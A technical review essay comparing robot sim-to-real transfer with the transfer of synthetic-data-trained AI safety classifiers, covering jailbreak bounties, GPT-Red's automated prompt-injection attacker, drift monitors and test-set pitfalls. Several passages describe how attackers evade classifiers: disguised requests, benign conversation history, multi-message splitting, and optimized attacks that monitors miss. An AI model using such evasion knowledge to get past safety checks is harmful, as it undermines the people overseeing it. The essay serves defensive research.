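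The team trained the exchange classifier on synthetic data in the same way as the earlier input classifier, but let it read the reply as well, so better training text does not explain its gain. The probe helped for a different reason. On attacks by red-teamers, its scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. A plausible explanation is that wording that fools one kind of classifier often fails to fool the other.

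The bounty results do not set an upper limit on what attackers can do. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could let attacks through, which no amount of training data would prevent.

### From generated attacks to human ones

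Constitutional Classifiers++ also provides some evidence that training on generated text carries over to attacks written by people. Cunningham and colleagues tested an activation probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. The best version missed about 1.4% of the attacks. Choosing red-teamers this way suggests that exchanges from other red-teamers may have been used in training, in which case the training data was not entirely synthetic.

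OpenAI has tried a method much closer to the learned opponents in robotics. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained a language model to write prompt injections while a set of defending models learned to resist them. Using many defenders kept the attacks varied, whereas an attacker facing only one often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In a controlled experiment with a smaller model, training against an attacker that kept learning produced a more robust defender than training against a fixed one.

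Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out entire datasets and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and up to 89% in one.

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on prompt injections that people wrote for a 2025 public competition. With one grading error corrected, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. This is encouraging, but people had written those attacks for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red, which could adapt its attacks, succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 in the same scenarios. Wallace and colleagues do not report how often people would succeed if they could adapt too.

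It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the generated attacks, because GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many ways and Wallace and colleagues did not test an otherwise identical model trained without GPT-Red. The results concern a model's own resistance to prompt injection, so they may not apply to a separate classifier that detects harmful requests. GPT-Red also had less training on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content.

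Jiang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. When they trained chatbots on generated attacks as well as plain safety examples, separate, human-written jailbreaks succeeded about two thirds less often than with the plain examples alone. But those jailbreaks were also a fixed set. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that success on fixed tests gives a false sense of security and recommends using human experts alongside automated attacks. Training on generated attacks clearly helps against existing human-written ones, but there is much less evidence on how it helps against people who adapt.

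### What an attack has to preserve

An attacker's wording must still get a useful answer from the model, which limits the set E(x) in the worst-case objective. Attackers can freely change a request's language, tone and format, but a disguise that hides the request's purpose from the classifier may also hide it from the model.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much disguising a request can reduce the accuracy of a model's answers. They applied two of the attacks that worked against the earlier classifiers to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without the attacks, 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half. Disguising a request can therefore make the answers much less useful to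 an attacker, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that other attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

An attacker's need for a useful answer helps detection most when the classifier reads the reply. However harmless the prompt looks, the reply has to contain the information in a form the attacker can recover. This need limits attackers less in subjects such as computer security, where an attacker and a legitimate professional may need the same answer, and when attackers can spread a request over several messages that each look harmless.

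Developers can build the same limit into training. In its jailbreak work, the GPT-Red team rejected generated attacks that would give a user no materially new information or did not resemble plausible conversations. Much like the cap on force in robotics, this stops the opponent from winning with attacks that would be useless in reality.

Successful attacks differ so much in what they give the attacker that counting them is a poor measure of the danger. In 2026, when Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available again with its safety classifiers, it also published an early draft of a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

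## Adapting after deployment

Attackers and ordinary users change what they write after a classifier is deployed, while the classifier usually stays the same until its developers update it. Many robots, by contrast, adjust within seconds. Several of the best-known successes of domain randomization rely on a policy that uses its recent movements to infer what kind of ground or load it is dealing with. Randomization trains such a policy in many different simulated environments. Chen and colleagues' favourable bounds also require a policy with memory.

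### How a walking robot infers its surroundings

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to cross rough ground without cameras. They used a learned motor model and randomized the simulator's physical properties, but found that these "were not sufficient" on rough terrain. So they also gave the policy a memory and trained it in two stages.

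In the first stage, a teacher policy learned to walk in simulation using information that a real robot lacks. It received the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any outside push. In the second stage, a student policy learned to copy the teacher's actions and its internal summary of the terrain, using only a history of readings from the robot's body. That history covers two seconds, or 100 observations, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning For Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024). The student controlled the robot during this stage, so it also learned from situations caused by its own mistakes.

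The student learned to react to events it could not see. When a front foot hit a step, the robot lifted that foot as high as 22.5 cm on the next swing, compared with 12.9 cm on flat ground. The training terrain was always rigid, yet the real robot walked through mud, snow and thick vegetation. It also climbed steps with a 10 kg load, although the simulator had never included one. The policy may have coped with mud and snow because they cause slips and trapped feet much like those it had encountered on hard ground. Lee and colleagues' field tests compared the policy with a conventional controller, so they do not separate the effect of memory from that of the teacher or the training terrain.

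*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), short for rapid motor adaptation, made the inference a separate step and tested this on A1, a 12 kg quadruped robot. During training, one network compresses 17 properties of the simulated world, such as friction, load and the strength of each motor, into eight numbers. The walking policy receives these numbers along with the robot's current state. A second network, the adaptation module, then learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of states and actions. It can do this because the difference between a joint's commanded and actual movement depends on the load and the ground. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second, while the walking policy acts 100 times a second.

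Kumar and colleagues tested each method in 3,000 simulated episodes, in which the conditions changed about once a second on average:

| Policy | Success |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary randomization, no estimate | 62.4% |
| Estimates the 17 physical values | 56.5% |
| Estimates the eight numbers (RMA) | 73.5% |
| Receives the true eight numbers | 76.2% |
| RMA with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |

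RMA closed about 80% of the performance gap between a policy trained with ordinary randomization and one given the true physical values. Estimating those values directly worked worse than not estimating anything. Several combinations of values can have the same effect on the robot, so a policy can choose the right action without knowing which combination is real.

With the module switched on, the real robot carried 12 kg, twice the heaviest load in training. With it switched off, the robot stopped making progress with loads above 8 kg. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit over ordinary randomization, because the walking policy had learned to rely on the module's estimates. In simulation, it did ten points worse without them than an ordinary policy trained without any estimates. Kumar and colleagues did not run that policy on the real robot, to limit damage to it.

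A later system for a humanoid robot makes no separate estimate. As He and Xu describe it, Radosavovic and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on histories of observations and actions from randomized simulations. The network then controlled the robot, Digit, as it walked outdoors, without any training on real data. Its weights stay fixed, and it uses the history to handle disturbances, much as a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

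### Testing inference on a real arm

All these systems combine memory with other improvements. In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of memory more cleanly. They trained every policy on the same randomized simulations, in which a robot arm had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. One policy received only the current state, while the others also received an estimate of the box's hidden properties, which a small network inferred from recent movements.

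The researchers trained this network in three ways: to predict the true physical values, to predict the next state, or to improve the policy's own results. They trained three policies of each type and ran each one 60 times on the real arm, with different surfaces and box contents. In a harder version of the task, the box's centre of mass varied too. The table shows average success rates:

| Policy | Simulation | Real arm | Simulation, varied centre of mass | Real arm, varied centre of mass |
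|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No estimate | 93% | 69% | 68% | 32% |
| Estimator predicts physical values | 97% | 71% | 67% | 33% |
| Estimator predicts the next state | 99% | 78% | 78% | 48% |
| Estimator improves the policy's results | 97% | 78% | 59% | 31% |

The best method raised real-world success by 9 points on the easier task and 16 on the harder one. A reality gap of 21 to 30 points remained, so adding inference to randomization did not make up for all of the simulator's errors. The low averages in the last row partly reflect one training run that failed even in simulation. That method's best policy reached 63% on the real arm in the harder task.

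In a separate simulated test, Iannotta and colleagues found that estimates from a history of 10 movements usually worked slightly better than estimates from 30. They attribute this to the start of each attempt, when a policy that relies on a long history has to act before that history is available.

Developers can also keep training a policy's weights on the real robot. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that developers seldom do this because trial-and-error learning is unstable and can involve dangerous movements. Their method penalizes unsafe movements and discourages changes to the weights that mattered most in simulation. It uses 100 attempts of up to ten seconds for each target position, or about 17 minutes at most, whereas RMA needs half a second of history.

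### What a classifier can observe

A classifier that reads a whole conversation has some history to learn from, and a system that follows an account over weeks has more. Hidden facts, such as who is writing and what they want, can matter as much to a text classifier as friction does to a robot.

Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that 20% of attackers' messages are mildly suspicious, compared with 1% of everyone else's. A single suspicious message raises the probability that an account belongs to an attacker from 0.01% to about 0.2%. Three in a row raise it to about 44% if the messages are independent, but often they aren't. A toxicologist might send as many suspicious messages as an attacker does, and seeing more of them would not help distinguish the two.

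An attacker can also choose the history, for example by opening with an hour of ordinary chemistry homework to make a later question look innocent. The robots don't face this problem, because nobody arranges the ground to mislead them. A classifier also has to learn how to use history. The robots trained on enormous numbers of simulated histories, but Kramár and colleagues' probes had very few multi-turn conversations to learn from. A developer who wants a classifier to adapt within a conversation therefore needs a generator that writes whole conversations, including ones in which the user rewords a request after a refusal.

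Robots and classifiers differ even more in the feedback they get. If a robot commands a joint to move ten degrees and the joint moves eight, the sensors report the error immediately. The estimator that learned to predict the next state got all its training signal from such comparisons. A classifier gets no similar feedback. Reviewers can check the messages it flags, but an attack it misses is left among the harmless messages and looks like one of them. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that correct labels typically do not arrive in real time, so a classifier can get much worse without producing any error signal.

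### Watching the scores

Without labels, a developer can still check whether the classifier's scores have changed. Leong tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. It computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 70% of the latest ones are, the statistic is at least 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold set using harmless text.

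The main experiment covered four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 combinations. The shifts were simulated. Each stream consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or public jailbreaks. In 86.8% of the combinations, the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With the smaller window, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect the change.

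This was an easy test, because the stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a further simulation with the 100-score window, the shifted messages had to make up about 20% of the stream before the monitor detected the change reliably. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect the change at 4% but needed about 930 messages. Even 4% is 400 times the rate of one attack in 10,000 messages. These monitors might detect a large campaign or a new group of users, but would probably miss a lone attacker.

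An alarm also doesn't mean the classifier has become less accurate. In one kind of shift, harmful passages were hidden in long documents, but the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless filler in 200 of the 300 examples. The monitor still detected the change. When Leong mixed ordinary prompts with code, creative writing and multi-turn chats, all harmless, the false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The suggested remedy is to recalibrate on representative traffic.

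The reverse failure, in which the monitor misses real attacks, is worse. Leong tested 22 attacks that an optimization program had designed to fool one of the classifiers. That classifier gave most of them scores like those of harmless prompts, and its monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. A successful attack gets a low score by definition, so a monitor that uses only the scores may have no unusual scores to detect. A second classifier can help. Llama Guard 3 gave most of the same attacks high scores, although its monitor detected them in only 14 of 40 runs.

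### Abstaining after an alarm

Leong also tested conformal prediction, which lets the classifier abstain when it is unsure. The method gives each message a set of possible labels that should contain the correct one 90% of the time. If the set contains both "harmful" and "harmless", or neither, the system abstains. The 90% guarantee holds only while new messages resemble the calibration examples, so after an alarm the system gives more weight to calibration examples that look like the new messages.

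The reweighting often failed. The table shows how often the set contained the correct label when the stream switched to paraphrased harmful requests:

| Classifier | Before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

The system sets the weights by training a small model to tell old messages from new ones using their embeddings. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated the two groups perfectly. It scored every old example as about equally unlike the new messages, so all the weights fell to the permitted minimum and the reweighting had almost no effect. Such separation is easy when embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and there are only a few hundred examples. On public jailbreaks, compressing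 the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test this compression on the other shifts.

The experiment also fell outside the conditions that the method's theory covers. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the later ones counted as harmful, so the labels changed along with the wording. Reweighting harmless examples cannot show how the classifier scores harmful ones. Reweighting, like a similarity filter, can only reuse examples the developer already has.

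### Correcting the verdicts

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) instead uses a limited number of new labels. Its method, RCV, leaves the safety classifier unchanged and adds small probes that read the classifier's internal state. The probes estimate the probability that a verdict disagrees with the operator's written policy, and RCV reverses the verdict if that probability exceeds one half. One probe checks "safe" verdicts for harmful content the classifier missed, and another checks "unsafe" verdicts for harmless content it blocked. Separate probes produced higher agreement with the policy than a single shared probe in all 60 comparisons.

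The tests used three classifiers and two collections of single-turn English exchanges, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. GPT-5-Nano applied the policy to supply the reference labels:

| Data and classifier | Agreement with policy | Missed unsafe content caught | Harmless content blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PKU-SafeRLHF: Llama Guard 3 | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: WildGuard | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
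| PKU-SafeRLHF: Beaver | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| WildGuardMix: Llama Guard 3 | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix: WildGuard | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix: Beaver | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

The 81% figure comes from the classifier that agreed least with the policy at the start, and its false alarms rose almost fivefold. Lowering the classifier's threshold would also catch more content and raise more false alarms, but that would not explain the whole gain, because probes given only the classifier's score caught a smaller share of the missed content in every test. The experiment involved no shift, since the probes were trained on the same collections that supplied the test examples. It measures how well RCV corrects a mismatch between the classifier's training labels and the operator's policy, which λ represents in the transfer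 bound.

In a separate study, Sandoval and Topcu simulated changing traffic with Llama Guard 3 and WildGuardMix. They excluded ten categories of harm from the probes' training, then mixed one category at a time into the traffic, raising its share steadily from zero to 30%. A monitor based on the probes' estimates detected the change in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, but raised false alarms on 14 of 90 unchanged streams. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor on the classifier's scores also detected all 100 changes, slightly later but with no false alarms on those streams, so the probes are not clearly the better detector.

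The probes' main advantage is that they can be retrained with few new labels. After an alarm, the system obtains labels for 300 messages at a time and refits the probes. In 79 of 100 episodes, the refitted system came within five percentage points of its earlier standard on both missed attacks and false alarms, typically after 600 labels. But the refitted probes caught a larger share of unsafe content than the old ones in only 44 of those 79 episodes, and the median gain was 1.4 points. Many of the alarms apparently came before the system needed much repair.

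Labelling would be harder on a real service, because attacks are usually so rare that a random sample of 300 messages would probably contain none. Repeated updates could also cause the monitor to miss later attacks, because each update adds the latest attack category to what the monitor treats as normal traffic. In two of five runs with several successive campaigns, a later campaign triggered no alarm.

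### When the guarded model changes

Updating the underlying language model can also cause problems for activation probes and other classifiers that read embeddings, because it can change the numbers they receive even if users write as before. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained simple classifiers to detect toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen models. They used 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic. They then added noise to the test embeddings and normalized their length, leaving the classifiers unchanged.

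At a noise level of 0.02, AUROC fell from 0.85 to about 0.50, which is chance. The classifiers' average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and they made 72% of their errors with confidence above 0.8. An operator who watched only the average confidence could easily have missed the failure.

Sahoo and colleagues simulated the changes, which were larger than their description suggests. They describe a noise level of 0.02 as a rotation of about one degree, but in their formula for random noise, 0.02 is the standard deviation in each of 896 dimensions. The total length of the noise is then about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, compared with an embedding of length 1, which gives an angle of about 31 degrees. They also report a collapse when they moved every embedding in the same direction. This is surprising because such a move adds nearly the same amount to every score of a linear classifier and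 should leave the ranking mostly intact. They did not test a real model update, and they list the size of real changes as an open question.

The experiment therefore shows that a large enough change can break a classifier without lowering its confidence much, but not that routine updates do so. Developers also know when they are about to update the model, so they can run a labelled test set through the new version before releasing it and retrain the probe if accuracy has fallen. This takes little work with synthetic text, because the prompts and labels can stay the same and only the activations have to be recomputed, although replies written by the old model may need replacing. Developers get no such notice when what users write changes, and they may have no examples of the new text.

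## Measuring transfer to deployed traffic

Roboticists can often measure transfer by watching the robot. Tobin and colleagues' robot picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts, and anyone watching could see which attempts failed. Those 40 attempts put the true success rate between about 83% and 99%, with 95% confidence. But the developer of a safety classifier sees only the scores it gives to deployed traffic. Attacks in that traffic are rare and unlabeled, and some use techniques that no defender has noticed yet.

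### How many flags are right

Suppose a million messages include 100 harmful ones. Suppose also that the classifier detects 43% of harmful messages at a 1% false-alarm rate, like McKenzie and colleagues' best probe. It catches 43 harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. Only 43 of its 10,042 flags are right, or about 0.4%. In general,

share of flags that are right = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

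where r is the share of messages that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

These rates are only illustrative, because the probe's figures come from balanced test sets and the true share of harmful messages varies between services. But the formula shows that when attacks are rare, reducing false alarms matters more than catching more attacks. Catching all 100 harmful messages would raise the share of correct flags only to 1%. Cutting false alarms to 0.01%, with detection still at 43%, would raise it to 30%.

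A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a larger model rereads the 10,042 flagged messages, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. About 39 harmful and 100 harmless messages remain, so 28% of the confirmed flags are right, and the larger model has processed only 1% of the traffic. The 57 attacks that the first classifier missed still get through. The operator can lower the first threshold to catch more of them, but the larger model then has more messages to check. The example is optimistic, because the harmless messages that reach the second check already looked suspicious.

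*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a simulation of this arrangement in which 1% of the outputs from an agent's tools carried an attack and the second check caught every attack it received. In applications seen in training, a probe trained on standard data stopped a median of 79% of successful attacks. A probe also trained on closely matched harmless examples stopped 95% with about as many checks. In new applications, the standard probe stopped 82% and the other stopped 80% with fewer checks. These figures are upper limits, because a real second check would miss some attacks. Attacks were also 100 times as common in the simulation as in the example above. At that rate, even the example's classifier would be correct in 30% of its flags.

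The false-alarm rate depends on whether the operator counts individual passages or whole conversations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets thresholds for whole conversations, because one false flag can interrupt a harmless session. If each harmless conversation has 50 passages, and each passage has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, about 5% of these conversations will get at least one.

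Measured transfer also depends on the harmless text in the test. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports that its system flagged five (6.6%) of 76 harmless conversations that resembled scams, such as real fraud alerts from banks. The paper treats this rate as a realistic upper bound for deployment, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 14.5%. Unfamiliar formatting can also cause false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, includes tests that wrap prompts in the format of a tool's output or bury them in other text. These changes mainly made the detectors flag more harmless messages.

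### Counting the attacks that got through

Reviewers can read all 10,042 flagged messages in the example and count the 43 attacks. To calculate the detection rate, they also need to know how many attacks the classifier missed. The 989,958 unflagged messages contain 57 missed attacks, or about one in 17,400. If the reviewers read 10,000 of these messages at random, they have a 56% chance of finding no attacks.

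If reviewers find no missed attacks in their sample, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that attacks make up no more than about 3 in 10,000 of the messages the classifier did not flag. That could still mean about 297 missed attacks, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 13% to 100%. Reviewers are more likely to find missed attacks if they read the messages that scored just below the threshold, but this will not find attacks that the classifier scored as clearly harmless.

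### Validation data from the same source

Because developers can learn so little about detection from traffic, they rely on test sets. The easiest to make is a validation set, which is synthetic data held out of training. If the same generator produced the training and validation data, both contain its common phrases, omissions and label errors. A high validation score then shows that the classifier has learned the task as it appears in that generator's data.

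Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, measured how strong such a shortcut can be by training classifiers to recognize a user's intent, such as changing a booking. When all the training text was synthetic, the average F1 score for two of the intents was 0.84. When they kept the synthetic examples for those two intents but used human text for all the others, the average fell to 0.38. They concluded that the classifier had learned to recognize the two intents by the generator's style. A safety classifier trained on synthetic attacks and real harmless chats could learn the same shortcut, and it would then score well on a validation set with the same mix.

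Carefully separating training and test data solves only part of the problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which trains a safety classifier on synthetic prompts, keeps each harmful prompt in the same set as its harmless counterpart, disguised versions and translations, so the classifier cannot score well by recognizing a topic from training. But the same pipeline produced both sets, so the split does not measure the reality gap between synthetic prompts and deployed traffic. The paper also tests the classifier on seven public benchmarks. It had modeled the style of its synthetic prompts on the published training data for four of them, so those four were not entirely unfamiliar.

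A stricter method is to hold out whole sources. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained activation probes to separate attacks from harmless text, using 18 datasets. Under ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing, AUROC was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

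Some datasets contained only attacks and others only harmless text, so a probe could often get the label right by recognizing the dataset. This explains only part of the gap, which was 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both. The overall AUROC may exaggerate the loss somewhat, because it pools scores from separately trained probes, which need not use the same scale. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) mentions an evaluation that also fixes one threshold at a low false-alarm rate and checks whether it still works on the dataset left out. This is closer to what operators need, because they have to choose a threshold before the new text arrives.

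An entry in PAN 2026, a competition on text analysis, shows how large the loss can be. In one task, systems received a request and an AI model's written reasoning about it, and had to label the reasoning as safe or unsafe. The reasoning in the training data ran to 40 to 56 steps on average and was in a single language. In the test data it averaged five steps and came in more than 15 languages. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, reports these macro F1 scores:

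| System | Validation | Test |
|---|---:|---:|
| XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Rules that look for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Decision trees using 28 text features | 0.502 | 0.362 |

Random guessing scores about 0.5 when the two labels are equally common, so the supervised XLM-RoBERTa model may have been no better than chance on the test. Condrey writes that the model with the best validation score had the worst test score, but two other systems did worse. The validation scores overstated every system's performance but still separated the two better systems from the two worse ones. A developer who used them to choose a model would have picked XLM-RoBERTa and lost 0.05, a much smaller mistake than using them to decide whether the model was ready for service.

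Condrey's final system asked language models whether the request was harmful and searched the reasoning for refusals in 22 languages. These checks depend less on the length and language of the reasoning. The system scored 0.66 and placed third of seven teams. The task used AI-written text rather than user traffic, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a deployed classifier.

In another PAN task, which was to tell human solutions from AI ones, Condrey found that the heading "Final Answer", typical of the model DeepSeek-R1, was a strong clue in training. The feature that detected it fired on 93.6% of the training examples but on none of the test examples.

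### Telling synthetic text from real text

A developer who has some unlabelled traffic can measure how much the synthetic text differs from it. In a classifier two-sample test, the developer mixes equal numbers of synthetic and real messages, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two sources are identical, the accuracy should be close to 50%. With 1,000 test messages, it will then fall between about 47% and 53% in 95% of tests, so an accuracy of 60% would be clear evidence of a difference.

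A classifier may score near 50% accuracy even when the sources differ, because it is too weak to detect the difference or the sample is too small. *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification and Statistical Evaluation of Adversarial Learning* (2026) uses other statistical tests to compare real and synthetic network data. It treats non-significant results as evidence against a difference, although they show only that the tests did not detect one.

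A pass is even less informative when attacks are rare. Suppose the synthetic text reproduces harmless traffic perfectly but contains nothing like the real attacks, which make up one message in 10,000. Even the best possible two-sample classifier would then be right only 50.005% of the time, so the synthetic text would pass despite lacking the attacks that the safety classifier needs to learn. Comparing only harmful messages would avoid this, but the developer would first have to find enough real attacks.

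The test also does not use the labels. It concerns only the divergence term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, so a pass gives no information about λ, which is large when the generator and the service's policy label similar messages differently.

Transfer can succeed even when the training data are easy to tell from the target data. Tobin and colleagues' crude simulated images were easy to tell from photographs, yet detectors trained on them worked on real images. In Fomin's study, a classifier could name the dataset a message came from with 96.6% accuracy, while the attack probes still reached an AUROC of 0.912 on datasets they had not seen. Researchers He and Xu call high accuracy on such a test a "shortcut warning", not a validated predictor of failed transfer.

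Fomin tried removing the directions in the probes' input that identified the dataset, and also tried adversarial training and reweighting the examples, but none of these closed the gap. The features that identified the dataset partly overlapped with those that identified attacks, so removing the dataset features can also remove information useful for detecting attacks. The test is probably most useful for finding what differs between the sources, such as the spelling or a missing kind of content.

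### How well robot claims are established

Seeing that a robot succeeded does not reveal why. The success might come from randomization, a better motor model or simply more training, and only a controlled comparison can separate these causes. He and Xu graded the comparison behind one central claim from each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning:

| Comparison behind the claim | All claims | Simulation to reality |
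|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| With results or systems that differ in many ways | 3 | 3 |
| The researchers' own, but with several differences | 36 | 6 |
| Only what was transferred differs | 130 | 31 |
| The same, with the spread of results reported | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 185 | 43 |

In 78.4% of the claims, the comparison isolated what the researchers had transferred, such as data or a trained policy. Only 8.1% also included the number of trials or training runs and a measure of how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replication, which they define as a group with no shared authors repeating the same comparison under similar conditions.

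These percentages do not describe the whole field. He and Xu chose the papers themselves, one person did the main grading, and the graded set ends in July 2026. The grades also ignore how large or realistic an effect is, so a well-controlled simulation can outrank a more informative test on a real robot. Still, the results suggest that robotics has many controlled comparisons but little evidence of how reliably they replicate.

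Some classifier research is strong by this standard. Checkervarty trained each probe on eight different samples of the data and reported how much the results varied. In three of the four tests for harmful replies, each prompt appeared once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a probe that recognized only the topic would score at chance. But the test sets contained equal numbers of positive and negative examples, unlike real traffic.

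### A comparison that would isolate style

A developer could measure what style randomization contributes by writing a fixed set of harmful and harmless situations and having the generator turn each into two messages. One would use the generator's ordinary style and the other a randomly drawn tone, language and format, with the same mix of styles for harmful and harmless messages. Someone would then label the finished messages. If the generator refused to write one version or changed the request, the developer would drop both.

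Training one classifier on each version would keep the requests and the amount of data equal. A third training set of the same size could use the ordinary style but cover more kinds of content, which would show whether varying style helps more than varying content. A fourth classifier, trained on labelled text from the target, would show how much improvement is possible. Checkervarty used such a ceiling, an AUROC of about 0.98, to separate flaws in the synthetic data from limits of the probe.

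The developer would need to repeat generation and training several times. With eight samples per size, Checkervarty's estimates of AUROC gain had a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01, so a true improvement of 0.01 could easily be missed.

The classifiers would then face three tests:

- Ordinary human text, with labels, would show whether style variation helps with human writing at all.
- Deployed traffic would show how many harmless messages each classifier flags and which attacks it catches in service.
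- Attacks that people wrote after training had ended would show whether the benefit lasts. Some of the attackers should be able to keep trying against each classifier.

Comparing two classifiers on deployed traffic requires labeling only the messages that one flags and the other does not, because attacks that both miss do not affect the difference between them. Suppose each classifier flags 10,000 of a million messages and they agree on 6,000. Reviewers would then need to label 8,000 messages. If they found 12 attacks that only the classifier trained with style variation caught, and 5 that only the one trained without it caught, the result would favor style variation. But chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time, so the developer would need several million messages for a firm answer.

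No published study appears to have run this full comparison for a safety classifier. The nearest is the intent experiment by Abbasiantaeb and colleagues. They generated 1,000 dialogues under each of four conditions, with the same sequences of intents, and tested two classifiers on messages from a real trip-planning service and on a public dataset written largely by trained crowd workers. The table shows accuracy:

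| Variation in the prompts | Real service, Llama | Real service, DistilRoBERTa | Public data, Llama | Public data, DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 66.0% | 63.4% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Topic only | 71.5% | 59.5% | 76.6% | 76.4% |
| Style only | 75.1% | 66.2% | 78.1% | 81.3% |
| Both | 72.2% | 67.1% | 77.4% | 78.5% |

Style variation alone improved accuracy in all four cases, by 1.8 to 9.1 points, and helped more on the real service, where users' language was more varied. This is the best direct evidence that varying style can help a text classifier transfer to real users. It does not show that style matters more than the kind of content, because the topic variation mostly changed names and numbers, such as the destination, and all four conditions covered the same intents. The results also come from a single generator and a task without attackers, and the main figures do not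 include a measure of variation between training runs.

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues also tried adding style by rewriting finished messages. This worked less well than asking for a style from the start in three of the four cases, and one rewriting model changed the user's intent in 7.41% of messages. A safety experiment that restyled finished requests could therefore underestimate the benefit of style.

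Safety research has covered other parts of the comparison. Sharma and colleagues' experiment on the number of transformations comes close, but it measured detection on constructed attacks, and some of the transformations were jailbreak techniques rather than ordinary styles. Two other projects trained chatbots rather than classifiers. *TRIDENT* reports that chatbots were safer when the wording of their safety training data was more varied, with the harmful intents and jailbreak tactics kept as similar as possible. Xiao and colleagues also tested safety examples with the style removed, which protected a chatbot less fully than examples in the matching style.

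More varied training data does not always help, even in ordinary classification. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes an automatic search for prompts that make generated examples as different from one another as possible. The search made the examples more varied, but the classifiers trained on them got worse on some tasks.
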